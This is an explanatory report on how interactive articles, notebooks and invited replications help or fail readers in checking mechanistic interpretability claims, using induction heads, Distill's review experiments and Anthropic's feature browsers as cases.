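# Do interactive articles and executable papers make interpretability claims easier to verify?

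## Mechanistic claims and five ways to check them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Engineers design the training process, but the steps the network uses to complete a sentence emerge from training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes recovering those steps as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test them. They usually publish a mechanistic claim, a statement that a specific part of a network performs a specific computation and thereby produces a behaviour.

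Many of the best-known interpretability claims appeared as web articles with interactive figures, as public notebooks (documents that combine text, code and the code's output) or as online tools. Supporters of these formats say they let readers check a claim for themselves. Sceptics suspect they mostly make a claim more convincing, whether or not it is right. To decide between these views, we need some knowledge of what happens inside a network and a more precise definition of "verify".

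### Parts of a network and how researchers test them

The examples below concern transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer adds to the numbers in this list, and the model uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The numbers computed inside the network as it processes a particular input are called its activations.

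MLP layers alternate with attention layers. MLP layers consist of neurons, units whose activation is a single number. Attention layers consist of attention heads, which move information between tokens. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed that a head performs two separate operations. It assigns a weight to each token so far (its attention pattern), and it copies some information from the heavily weighted tokens to the current position. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs are added together, so a researcher can remove one and leave the others running.

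Terms above this level are interpretive. A feature is a neuron, or a direction in the network's activations, that researchers say represents something a person can name. A circuit is a set of connected parts that they say carry out one task together. These interpretations can be wrong because, as Sharkey and colleagues note, single neurons and single attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and attention patterns can mislead.

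To find out whether a part matters, researchers intervene: they change or remove it and measure what happens to the output. Ablation removes it, either by setting its output to zero or by replacing that output with its average over many inputs. Activation patching uses two prompts. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the second prompt, swaps in the activation that one component had on the first, and looks at how far the answer moves towards "Paris". Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the usual score for a component *k* as

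$$\Delta_F(k) = F\big(M(x_{\text{corr}} \text{ with } a_k^{\text{clean}})\big) - F\big(M(x_{\text{corr}})\big)$$

where *M* is the model, *x*<sub>corr</sub> the second or "corrupted" prompt, *a*<sub>k</sub><sup>clean</sup> the activation from the first, and *F* a measure such as the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome". Patching in this direction tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one, tests whether it is necessary, a difference that *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) treats as essential to reading any result.

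Interventions are stronger evidence than pictures, but their results can depend on how researchers set them up. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that changing either the metric or the method of corrupting the prompt could change the result. When researchers ablate one attention head, other parts of the network often make up some of the loss (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*), so a small drop in performance does not prove that the head contributed nothing.

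### Four kinds of publication

A static paper, usually a PDF, has fixed text and figures. An interactive article is a web publication whose figures respond to the reader but usually show results that the authors computed in advance. An executable paper includes the code, data and software environment that produce its results, so a reader can run the code. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) recommends something close to this for all computational research: the input data, the methods "ideally in executable form", and details of the operating system, hardware and software libraries. A hosted tool runs a model on whatever input the reader types.

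The differences between them are easy to miss on screen. The interactive article by Elhage and colleagues, from the AI company Anthropic, belongs to a series modelled partly on an earlier one in the web journal Distill. Its readers can isolate attention heads and hover over tokens in a passage the authors chose. Inside the company, the team also had something like a hosted tool, a website where they could edit the text and watch the activations change. They say it was very important to how their thinking evolved, but it was not part of the article.

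### The five checks

"Verify" can mean any of five activities, and each of them leaves some errors standing.

| Check | What the reader does | What passing shows | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Looks at the evidence the authors supply, including evidence they did not pick out in the text | The evidence exists and fits the authors' description | Faulty code behind the figure; unrepresentative examples; a pattern that has no effect on the output |
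| Re-execution | Runs the authors' own code on their own data | The reported result does come from that code and data | Any mistake in the code or data; a wrong step from the number to the claim |
| Variation | Changes inputs, settings or interventions within the authors' setup | The result does not hang on one particular choice | Faults in the code common to every run; choices the setup does not let the reader change |
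| Replication | Tests the claim again with independently written code or newly gathered data | The result does not come from one team's software or sample | A flaw in the method or definition that both teams use |
| Generalisation test | Tries the claim on other inputs, tasks or models than those it was found on | How far the claim reaches | A measure that misses the behaviour in question everywhere |

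Other fields have words for most of these checks, but they do not agree on them. The National Academies define reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, which is called re-execution here. They define replicability as getting consistent results across studies that each gathered their own data, and generalizability as the extent to which results apply in other contexts. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), computing's main professional society, explains that ACM used "reproducibility" and "replicability" the other way round until May 2020, when it swapped them to match other sciences. According to The Turing Way, an online handbook on research practice, microbiology and immunology tend to follow the older ACM usage, while economists and political scientists use the two words interchangeably.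 The handbook calls a result "robust" if it survives a different analysis of the same data. Some of what it calls robustness counts here as variation, but it counts as replication when a second team writes its own code.

The distinctions matter because a result can pass one check and fail the next. For example, the National Academies note that if nobody notices an error in the code, a second run repeats it exactly. In the SCORE programme, 865 researchers tested published findings in the social and behavioural sciences. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that when teams repeated the analyses of 143 papers on the same data, 74% came out at least approximately as reported and 54% precisely. When independent analysts made their own reasonable choices with the same data, across 100 papers, 34% of reanalyses came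 within a narrow margin of the original result. New data supported the original finding in 49% of 164 attempts. These rates are weak evidence about neural networks, where a researcher can often rerun the exact network that was studied. The more useful finding is that the different measures of credibility were only weakly related, which is a reason not to substitute one check for another. Western University's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, an account of the first of these studies, describes successful re-execution as a baseline quality check.

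### One claim, checked five ways

Elhage and colleagues studied two-layer transformers with only attention heads and found heads that they named induction heads. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, the head raises the probability of B, a pattern usually written as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" appears earlier in the text, the model is more likely to predict "Dursley" after a second "Mrs".

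The mechanism takes two heads. One in the first layer records at each position which token came just before it. The induction head, in the second layer, attends to the position whose record matches the current token and copies the token at that position. This is a narrow claim about particular heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) made a much broader one in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, arguing that such heads might account for most in-context learning, the ability of a language model to make better use of a prompt as the prompt gets longer. They graded their evidence for the broad claim as strong and causal in small attention-only models, and as medium and correlational in large ones.

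**Inspection.** The 2021 article has an interactive figure of attention patterns over the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. A reader who isolates the induction heads can see them attend to earlier copies of the token that comes next. Elhage and colleagues warned that one well-known paragraph cannot give high confidence about how the heads behave in general, and also showed the same heads working on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Even a clear pattern doesn't show whether the model needs it. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed snippets of copied tokens into the training text of models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters. The snippets reliably increased visible induction activity but did not consistently improve performance on tasks the models had to learn from a few examples. Ablating the top 2% of induction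 heads in each layer caused the largest relative loss in the models trained only on natural text, which looking at the heads would not have revealed.

**Re-execution.** Researchers now compute an induction score for each head. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, feed a model fifty random tokens, *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>50</sub>, followed by the same fifty again, *r*′<sub>1</sub> to *r*′<sub>50</sub>, and add up the attention from each repeated token to the token that followed its first appearance:

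$$S_I = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

They average this over 1,000 sequences and scale it to lie between 0 and 1. Their code and data are public, so a reader can confirm that a given head gets the score they report. But if an indexing error made a program measure attention to *r*<sub>i</sub> instead of *r*<sub>i+1</sub>, every run would give high scores to heads that merely find the earlier copy of the current token.

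**Variation.** Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. They called the choice of positions somewhat arbitrary, tried others, and reached the same conclusions. In Yin and Steinhardt's study, by contrast, changing which heads were ablated changed the result. They first ablated the highest-scoring induction heads, which reduced accuracy on few-shot tasks (tasks that the prompt demonstrates with a handful of examples) more than ablating random heads did. But some of those heads also scored highly as function vector heads, whose activations compactly encode the task. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function vector heads, ablating induction heads in models above one billion parameters reduced accuracy only about as much as ablating random heads.

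**Replication.** Two outside researchers tested the narrow claim and published comments alongside the 2022 article. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported that his group had found induction heads in its own two-layer models. The group replaced the heads' attention with idealised versions of what the theory predicts and measured how much of the loss from ablation this recovered. The replacement recovered 99% for the first-layer head. For the induction head, a simple rule recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, also from Redwood Research, reports a further test on a two-layer model, using a method that swaps activations the hypothesis treats as interchangeable. A naive version of the induction hypothesis explained 35% of the loss there, and a somewhat more general version explained 89%. The two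 sets of percentages come from different measures and can't be compared directly, but both tests support the reading that the heads are real and the textbook description of them is incomplete. The other commenter, Tom Lieberum, then a master's student, found likely induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo by applying the article's definition. He needed an exact written criterion to do this, which a static paper can supply just as well.

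**Generalisation test.** Lieberum's result already extends beyond the models in which Anthropic found the heads, and later work goes further. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top induction scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small open models, where a random head would score about 0.011. The heads can also be necessary for a behaviour. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating all induction heads reduced two models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to chance on a synthetic prediction task, while ablating the same number of other heads at random had little effect.

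The broad claim has fared worse. Across twelve models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function vector heads, increasingly so in larger models. By Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more in most of the larger models. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "in-context learning" means. Olsson and colleagues stated their definition and explained why they preferred it to few-shot learning, but other researchers later treated the two as the same. Extending the original measurements to more models would not have exposed the difference, because they would have used the same measure. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds the same split between the two measures in three further models.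 It also finds that models that gain layers during training, or pass through the same layers repeatedly, rely more on induction heads than an ordinary model does.

### Verification and persuasion

A reader can come away from any of these checks more confident without being better informed. In this report, verification means that the reader's belief comes to depend on whether the claim is true: had the claim been false, the same reader with the same material would probably have ended up doubting it. Persuasion means that belief rises either way. Probability theory gives a compact form of the difference. If *E* is what the reader observes,

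$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{claim true})}{P(E \mid \text{claim false})}$$

When the fraction is close to 1, the observation ought to leave belief where it was, however vivid it is.

When a reader hovers over the second "Mrs" and sees the head attend to "Dursley", the head could be an induction head or a simpler head that attends to any earlier token likely to follow "Mrs". The observation does little to distinguish between them. Repeated random tokens contain no likely successors for the simpler head to attend to, which is why Olsson and colleagues included random sequences in their definition. A display of ordinary text and a display of random tokens can be equally interactive and pleasant to use, but only the random tokens separate the two hypotheses. A null baseline, which runs the same analysis where there is nothing to find, such as on a network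 with random weights, helps estimate the denominator of the fraction.

Persuasion in this sense doesn't require an intent to mislead, and it also occurs outside web articles. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism, each credible on its own. A third study later found that both were partly right and that their methods were too different for a direct comparison.

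### The case for interactive formats

Elhage and colleagues argue that without visualisations, researchers have to fall back on summary statistics, a very limited way to understand something as complicated as a neural network. They add that interfaces support "both exploration and rigor" when people use them to ask the right questions. These arguments show that interactive formats make published claims easier to verify only if five premises hold.

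1. **The formats expose the evidence that the claim rests on.** They certainly have room for more of it. Elhage and colleagues could link full lists of the largest entries in their models' weight matrices next to the examples they had selected. Whether the exposed material is the evidence that supports the claim, or an illustration of it, varies from figure to figure.

2. **Readers use what is exposed.** A control that nobody touches checks nothing. The premise does not require every reader to take part, though, since one sceptic who finds a fault and publishes it can serve all the others.

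3. **Using it makes readers better judges, and not only surer ones.** This is the distinction between verification and persuasion, applied to people. It is an empirical matter, and a reader's own sense of having understood cannot settle it.

4. **The material keeps working.** A PDF needs little upkeep. Code depends on software libraries that change, and a hosted tool on somebody continuing to pay for the server.

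5. **What can be checked is what is likely to be wrong.** Induction heads give a mixed answer here. A reader with a viewer and a box for typing in random tokens could have tested the narrow claim quite severely. The weak points of the broad claim were an overlap between two types of head and a measure that did not track few-shot learning, and to find them Yin and Steinhardt had to design new ablations and run them on twelve models.

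## Distill and the publication of interactive research articles

Distill was an online journal of machine learning research that specialised in interactive articles. Shan Carter and Chris Olah, both of Google's AI research group Google Brain, launched it in March 2017 with support from OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research. It had been publishing informally since 2016 and stopped taking submissions in 2021. Its editors had founded it to improve explanations, but they also tried several ways of letting outsiders check published work.

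### What the founders promised

Carter and Olah (2017) announced the launch of *Distill* and gave its purpose as "supporting human understanding of machine learning". They planned a journal, prizes for good explanations and software for making interactive articles. They wrote that existing journals could not publish interactive figures and that the researchers who made them therefore got no academic credit.

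Two days later Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, set out the reasoning. Research debt is their name for the work that nobody has put into explaining and digesting new results. An author explains an idea once, but every reader pays for a poor explanation. If *N* researchers are all trying to follow each other's work, the cost to each of them grows roughly as

$$a + bN$$

where *a* is the effort of explaining one's own ideas and *b* the effort of understanding one colleague's. An author who spends more on *a* lowers *b* for everyone else. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 30 hours.

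This argument is about the effort of understanding research, and it applies equally to false results, which a good explanation also makes quicker to absorb. Olah and Carter mention reproducibility only in a side note, where they observe that researchers whose work doesn't reproduce have a reason to obscure it, though they did not think this was the main cause of bad explanations. The one connection they drew with correctness was that people who cannot explain an idea well often don't fully understand it. As an example, the journal's editors later described how Gabriel Goh, while building an interactive diagram about momentum (a method for speeding up training), found gaps in the reasoning behind it. This helps the author before publication but gives the reader no new way to check the result.

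A second launch announcement, *Distill* (Nielsen, 2017), came closer to promising verification. Michael Nielsen, a member of the steering committee, imagined readers who could change a model, try out a hypothesis and immediately see what happened, which is what variation means here. But he called this an ideal and gave faster understanding as its benefit. Distill's first articles explained existing techniques. The journal's home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, does list transparency among its aims, so that people can understand machine learning and control it safely. Mohamed and King (2017), who announced DeepMind's support, valued clear communication because it helps researchers share, discuss and build on findings.

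By the following year, checking had become an explicit aim. Distill (2018), an editorial on the journal's progress, introduced the term "active reproducibility" for making it convenient, as well as technically possible, to reproduce a result. Several articles now paired their interactive diagrams with notebooks that readers could run in a browser without installing anything. More than 6,000 readers had opened a notebook, about 3% of the roughly 200,000 who viewed articles with notebook links. That is a large number of people who could have checked the results, but the editors did not report how many ran the code, changed anything or found a fault.

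### Reviews in public

Distill's rules for authors required an article to advance the research community's dialogue, communicate outstandingly well and show scientific integrity. Integrity meant reporting results accurately, being open about weaknesses and making sure that the high-level description matched the results. That last requirement addresses an error that re-running code cannot find, a wrong inference from the results to the claim. Reviewers had a worksheet, which authors could also use on their own drafts. None of the criteria required reviewers to run the authors' code.

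Authors kept each article in a repository on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and reviewers posted their comments there as "issues", the site's problem reports. Distill made the repository public when it published the article, so readers could see what the reviewers had questioned and how the authors had answered. Readers could keep raising issues after publication. If an author left a significant one unaddressed, Distill might display it in the article's margin, where people who would never have looked for a later rebuttal would see it. The editors' 2018 examples of reader participation were modest: corrected typos, more thorough editing passes and some discussions with the author.

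Making reviews public does not ensure that the reviewers are independent. In June 2018 Kent Anderson, a former publisher of several medical and scientific journals, attacked Distill's independence in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher?* (2018). Anderson wrote that it was tempting to dismiss Distill as a "corporate vanity journal". By Anderson's count, 21 of its 26 authors were Google employees and 12 were editors of the journal. The 12 are bylines rather than people (six for Olah, five for Carter and one for Arvind Satyanarayan, who became an editor only after publishing), so the 21 presumably are too. Google also owned the web domain, and Anderson could find no sign that Distill existed as a separate organisation.

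Anderson objected that disinterested evaluation requires independence from the source of the work, but did not identify a wrong result in any article and found the use of GitHub for review intriguing. Stephen Downes, who runs a website on learning and knowledge, replied that researchers already took Distill seriously and that scholarly publishing was what needed to change. Downes may well be right about Distill's reputation, but his reply doesn't address the objection about independence. Two months after Anderson's article, the editors changed their procedure for conflicts of interest. Distill had previously relied on members of its own steering committee when an editor submitted an article. It would now appoint an acting editor from the research community, at arm's length from the authors, and name that person in the public review log.

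### The discussion of adversarial examples

In 2019 Distill organised a public examination of a prominent paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019). Adversarial examples are inputs with small alterations that make a classifier get them wrong. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues attributed them to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that help predict the correct label but that people can't make sense of and that a small alteration can flip.

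The main experiment used training images that had been altered until an existing network misclassified them, each labelled with the network's mistaken class. A dog that the network took for a cat, for example, was labelled "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. A new network trained on it nevertheless learned to classify ordinary, correctly labelled images, so the alterations must have carried information that distinguishes cats from dogs. A second experiment used a training set built from the internal representations of a network that already resisted adversarial examples. Networks trained on this set in the normal way acquired some of that resistance.

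*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) contains six comments, with replies, that Distill invited from researchers already working on the paper's result and from other experts. It reports that some commenters spent weeks on new experiments. Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who were both sceptical at first, each wrote their own code for the main experiment and got the same result. Nakkiran also varied the settings and found that the effect persisted. No commenter reported a failed replication. These replications matter because researchers in this field have to attack their own defences, and can easily fool themselves by using a weak attack.

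Other experiments tested the interpretation. Goh asked whether the alterations had added ordinary, recognisable features along with the imperceptible ones. In a version with random new labels, recognisable features made a small contribution to the result. Goh found no evidence of this in another version, where all images of one class received the same wrong label. In that version, the recognisable features still point to the original class, so a network that relied on them would misclassify ordinary images. Eric Wallace showed that networks can also learn something useful from another model's ordinary mistakes, and suggested that the original result was one case of a broader effect. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing about real images, which suggests that some adversarial examples are bugs.

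The comments changed how Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) described their claims. *Discussion and Author Responses* lists two "non-claims": they had not meant that adversarial examples can never be bugs, or that the dataset alone causes them. They promised to make both points explicit in the paper, whose title was blunter. They kept their main thesis, that fixing the bugs in a model will not get rid of adversarial examples. They also ran new experiments in response to a comment by Reiichiro Nakano, who had found that style transfer, a technique for redrawing one image in the style of another, works better with networks that resist adversarial examples. They measured this resistance layer by layer and found that the more resistant layers did seem to work better for style transfer.

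This discussion came closest of everything Distill tried to verification in the sense used here, because commenters would have had a good chance of publicly exposing a false claim. Interactive figures had little to do with it, since the paper under discussion was a PDF. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues credit the release of code, models and datasets with making the replications much easier. Distill also published the commenters' work as research in its own right, which gave them a reason to spend weeks on the replications.

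### The Circuits thread

The next experiment, a series of short articles called the Circuits thread, made mechanistic claims about InceptionV1, a vision network with around 10,000 neurons. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) opened the series in March with *Zoom In*. They proposed that networks contain meaningful features, that the connections between features form circuits people can understand, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They admitted that interpretability researchers had no shared way of evaluating such work and suggested borrowing falsifiability from the natural sciences. They argued that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do.

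Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) used a family of neurons that seem to detect curves as their main test case. They wrote *Curve Detectors* for readers who doubted that such neurons exist, hoping to persuade them or at least to locate the disagreement more precisely. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images with no curve, without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to them. When the neuron fired strongly, it was highly selective for curves. But it seldom fires strongly, and most of the images that counted as curves seemed to produce a weak response or none, which the researchers attributed partly to labelling errors. On a measure that gave more weight to stronger responses, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. A sceptical reader can see both results, and may reasonably object that an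 author did the labelling or ask which measure is right.

Readers could also reproduce the figures in Colab, Google's service for running notebooks in a browser, while the underlying software still worked. The links were easy to miss because they were buttons that didn't contain the word "Colab", so searching an article for it found nothing.

The same team ran a more demanding test in *Curve Circuits* (2021). They used their account of how InceptionV1 detects curves to build artificial curve neurons, choosing the weights by hand. The artificial neurons responded much as the natural ones did to synthetic curves of many sizes and orientations. If the account had left out something essential, the artificial neurons would probably have responded differently to at least some of those curves.

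Distill promised to intersperse the articles with critical commentary by experts in adjacent fields. Earlier authors in the thread would decide what to include, and an uninvolved editor would step in if they disagreed. The thread's index lists nine articles and no separate comments. Criticism reached the authors through other channels, including an open Slack workspace with more than 300 members. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues credit neuroscientists with sharing "hard-won lessons" about method. One of these neuroscientists, Brian Wandell, pressed the team in 2019 about tuning curves, which show how a neuron's response changes with the stimulus, and about the importance of studying neurons in families. Both became part of the evidence for curve detectors. Outside criticism therefore improved the research, but readers learn of it mainly from the acknowledgements and cannot tell which objections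 the authors rejected.

### What the articles cost and why the journal stopped

In July 2021 Distill's editors announced a one-year break, which has since become indefinite (Distill, 2021). Authors often spent more than 100 hours writing and illustrating an article. For some early articles, volunteer editors spent another 50 hours or more helping with diagrams, writing style and presentation. The 2018 editorial put this kind of mentoring at 20 to 80 hours per article. These hours went into communication, so they would have uncovered a wrong result only by accident. The research took additional time. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues expected to need a week to understand their curve neurons but spent months.

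Several Distill editors burned out, and they blamed conflicting duties as much as the workload. An editor who had spent weeks helping an author then had to accept or reject the article. Some authors offered their editors co-authorship, which would have fairly credited the editors' work but kept them from judging the article independently. Few people had the skills and enthusiasm to write for Distill, so many of its articles came from its editors. Distill turned down several of these to avoid looking corrupt, even though it thought readers would have valued them.

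The editors had also stopped believing that a journal would win academic credit for unconventional work, as they had originally expected. They concluded that open-minded institutions would respect a good article wherever it appeared and that conservative ones were not persuaded by a journal. They now thought the main obstacle was the effort these articles took and the rare combination of scientific and design skills they required.

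AI coding tools can ease only part of that bottleneck. They can do some of the programming, but someone still has to decide what a figure should show and whether it shows it fairly. In April 2025, *Distilling Research at Scale* (Oderinwale, 2025) still described research debt as growing because explanation had not kept pace with the volume of new research. When an interactive article takes 100 hours to make, its polish is weak evidence that somebody thought hard about the result. If AI tools reduce that time, polish becomes even weaker evidence.

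The editors also had doubts about peer review. They wrote that it was unclear how well it catches errors, and that most papers interest only a handful of researchers, the same people journals ask to review them. They wanted reviewers to concentrate on controversial and important papers. As evidence, they said that reviewers had been willing to put "orders of magnitude more energy" than usual into the discussion format. This is an impression, drawn largely from a prominent paper and from commenters who knew Distill would publish their work. It is a good reason to organise more such discussions, but it doesn't measure how many errors ordinary reviewers catch or miss.

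### Self-publication and invited replications

The editors now recommended self-publication for most articles, and they left their web template free for anyone to use. Anthropic's researchers publish their articles on their own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, which began in 2021 with the article by Elhage and colleagues. Olah, who had moved to Anthropic, is among the authors.

The thread kept one of Distill's experiments in a reduced form. Olsson and colleagues invited outside researchers who were studying induction heads to contribute to a "Comments & Replications" section at the end of their 2022 article on the subject. Adam Scherlis and Tom Lieberum supplied the replications described earlier. Lieberum also built an interactive viewer for the public models' attention heads and discussed the minimum length of text that a model needs in training to form induction heads, about which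 the article had only speculated. Lieberum had seen models learn induction from synthetic sequences of just four tokens, and suspected that the minimum depends more on the data than on the model. Neither researcher tested the article's broad claim about in-context learning, which later work has undermined.

Anthropic's "Toy Models of Superposition," also from 2022, drew a larger response. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. The paper trained very small networks whose features were known in advance and mapped the conditions under which the features overlap.

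| Who | What they repeated | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| Kshitij Sachan, Redwood Research | All plots in the sections on basic results and on phase changes, and one on geometry | The maps look quite different with other activation functions |
| Tom McGrath, DeepMind | The experiments in the same first two sections | An exact solution for two features sharing one dimension |
| Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing, OpenAI | Plots similar to those on basic results, geometry and sudden jumps during training | A remark that replication had been surprisingly easy |
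| Spencer Becker-Kahn, Future of Humanity Institute | Some of the key graphs of the basic results | Further plots from very small models, consistent with the article's account |
| Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer | Several of the results | A way of training toy models whose neurons each represent a single feature |
| Marius Hobbhahn, University of Tübingen | The basic results and the whole section on features that line up with neurons | A replication of most findings in a follow-up article |

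Schiefer was an author of the original article, so that group was only partly independent. The other groups' work gives good protection against bugs in the original code, the kind of error that replication is best at catching. The original authors replied to Wu and Mossing that they now had more confidence that the results did not come from "an idiosyncratic quirk or bug" in their code. McGrath's solution also revealed an exception to the article's account, in which the network gives opposite weights to two features that share one dimension. McGrath found a case in which the network gives them similar weights, about 1/√2 each, when both features are important and occur often. The original authors replied that they had not realised this could happen with uncorrelated features.

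Tiny networks take little compute to train, which helps explain why so many people repeated this work. The practice is harder to extend to articles about Anthropic's own large models because outsiders do not have the weights.

Selection is a more serious weakness. Anthropic's researchers invited people who were already working on the subject or had discussed early results with them, and every replication printed with the two articles succeeded. If one had failed, the researchers would have decided whether to print it, and they might reasonably have fixed the problem before publishing. Readers would see successes whether or not there had been failures, so the printed successes are weaker evidence than they seem. The details that a polite endorsement would have omitted are more persuasive, such as Sachan's finding about activation functions, or Scherlis's that the textbook rule for an induction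 head was incomplete. Distill also invited its commenters, but its editors had not written the paper under discussion.

An independent editor also provided a public record of the reviews and could reject an article. Without one, Anthropic's authors can publish small or unfinished work quickly. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), for example, presents preliminary findings as an informal note. They can also correct an article after publication, as they did with a diagram of how attention heads combine. The conflict of interest that Anderson complained of is at least visible, because the articles appear on a company's website rather than in a neutral journal.

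Outsiders can also publish replications, without an invitation. One reader of the toy-models article replicated every plot in it and published the result on a personal website as *Toy Models of Superposition – Code Companion* (2024). *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a replication posted on the Alignment Forum, came with newly written public code because the AI company Conjecture had kept the original code proprietary. The interpretability company Goodfire published *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which repeats one of Anthropic's more recent methods, on its own site. But a reader of the original article may never come across any of these. Distill could print an unanswered objection in the margin next to the claim, whereas on Anthropic's site only Anthropic can do that.

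## What a reader can and cannot see in an interactive figure

Interactive articles make inspection easier than any other check. How much a reader can learn from it depends on which data the authors chose in advance to run through the network, which activations they chose to display and which view they chose to open first. Articles about neural networks often use three kinds of display.

| Display | What the reader sees | What the authors chose | What stays out of sight |
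|---|---|---|---|
| Feature page | Snippets of text on which a feature was active, a histogram of its activations, the words it promotes | The text collection, the range of activations to sample, the order of the snippets | Text where the feature should have been active and wasn't; effects through later layers |
| Synthetic image | An image that a program built to excite a vision neuron | The penalty that keeps the image from turning into noise | Ordinary images, and whatever excites the neuron weakly |
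| Attention viewer | Which earlier tokens a head attends to | The texts, and the score that decides which texts and heads come first | What the head copies, and whether the output depends on it |

### Feature pages

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, published a page for every feature they had found in a transformer with a single layer. They wanted units that were easier to interpret than neurons, since one neuron in the model responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

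$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **x** holds the activations of the layer's 512 neurons at one token, **d**<sub>i</sub> is the direction of feature *i*, *f*<sub>i</sub>(**x**) is how strongly that feature is active, and **b** is a constant. Training penalises active features, so most features are at zero for any one token. The most closely studied list has 4,096 features.

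The snippets on a feature page come from running text through the model. The promoted words are the next tokens whose scores rise most when the feature is active, and the researchers calculate these from the model's weights instead. Many pages also carry a short label, which is an interpretation rather than a measurement.

Readers can check a feature's promoted words against its snippets. The autoencoder is trained only on the layer's activations, not on the model's output, so its training doesn't force the two to match. One feature is active on Arabic script and also promotes Arabic characters, which is good evidence that the model uses it as an Arabic-script feature.

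A mismatch between a feature's labels and the rest of its page can be just as informative. One page on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature pages, has labels that describe terms related to technology, tools and visual content. The feature's ten most promoted tokens include "mith", "poons", "pring" and "uggest", and all ten become ordinary words with an "s" in front. The first three snippets highlight "tests", "hooks" and "drawings". Without running any code, a reader could reasonably suspect that the feature has more to do with the letter "s" than with technology.

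Snippets of this kind can't show what a feature misses, because they were chosen for activating it. The Arabic feature, for instance, did not activate on the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the". Bricken and colleagues found this by looking at random Arabic text, where a different feature was active in exactly those places.

### Opening what the authors did not pick

The best argument for inspection is that it lets readers detect cherry-picking. Bricken and colleagues described four features in detail, for Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of encoding data as text), and admitted that they were "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". In a static paper, readers would have to trust them about the other four thousand. In their interactive paper, every feature has a page in the same layout, and readers can sort the features at random. If only one feature in ten made sense and Bricken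 and colleagues had described the best four, a reader who checked thirty random pages would find about three features that made sense, and the check would take about an hour.

The team also invited readers to repeat its rating experiment. One of the authors, Adam Jermyn, scored 412 sets of snippets from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. A reader who disagrees with Jermyn's standards can apply different ones to the same material, though the browser shows whether an entry is a feature or a neuron. The team had left out 460 features that were never or almost never active.

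In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and again published a feature browser. The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and is named after it. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an outside reader used the published diagram to question that name, estimating by eye that it fits less than 10% of the feature's activations. According to Anthropic's own automated ratings, the text in the median case has nothing to do with the bridge.

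One of the reader's co-authors replied that strong activations deserve more weight, because removing weak ones harms the model's predictions less. Whether the name is good enough depends on how it is used. The name explains why the model became preoccupied with the bridge when Anthropic forced the feature far above its normal maximum. But if a "code error" feature behaved the same way, and an alarm went off whenever it was active, most of the alarms would be false.

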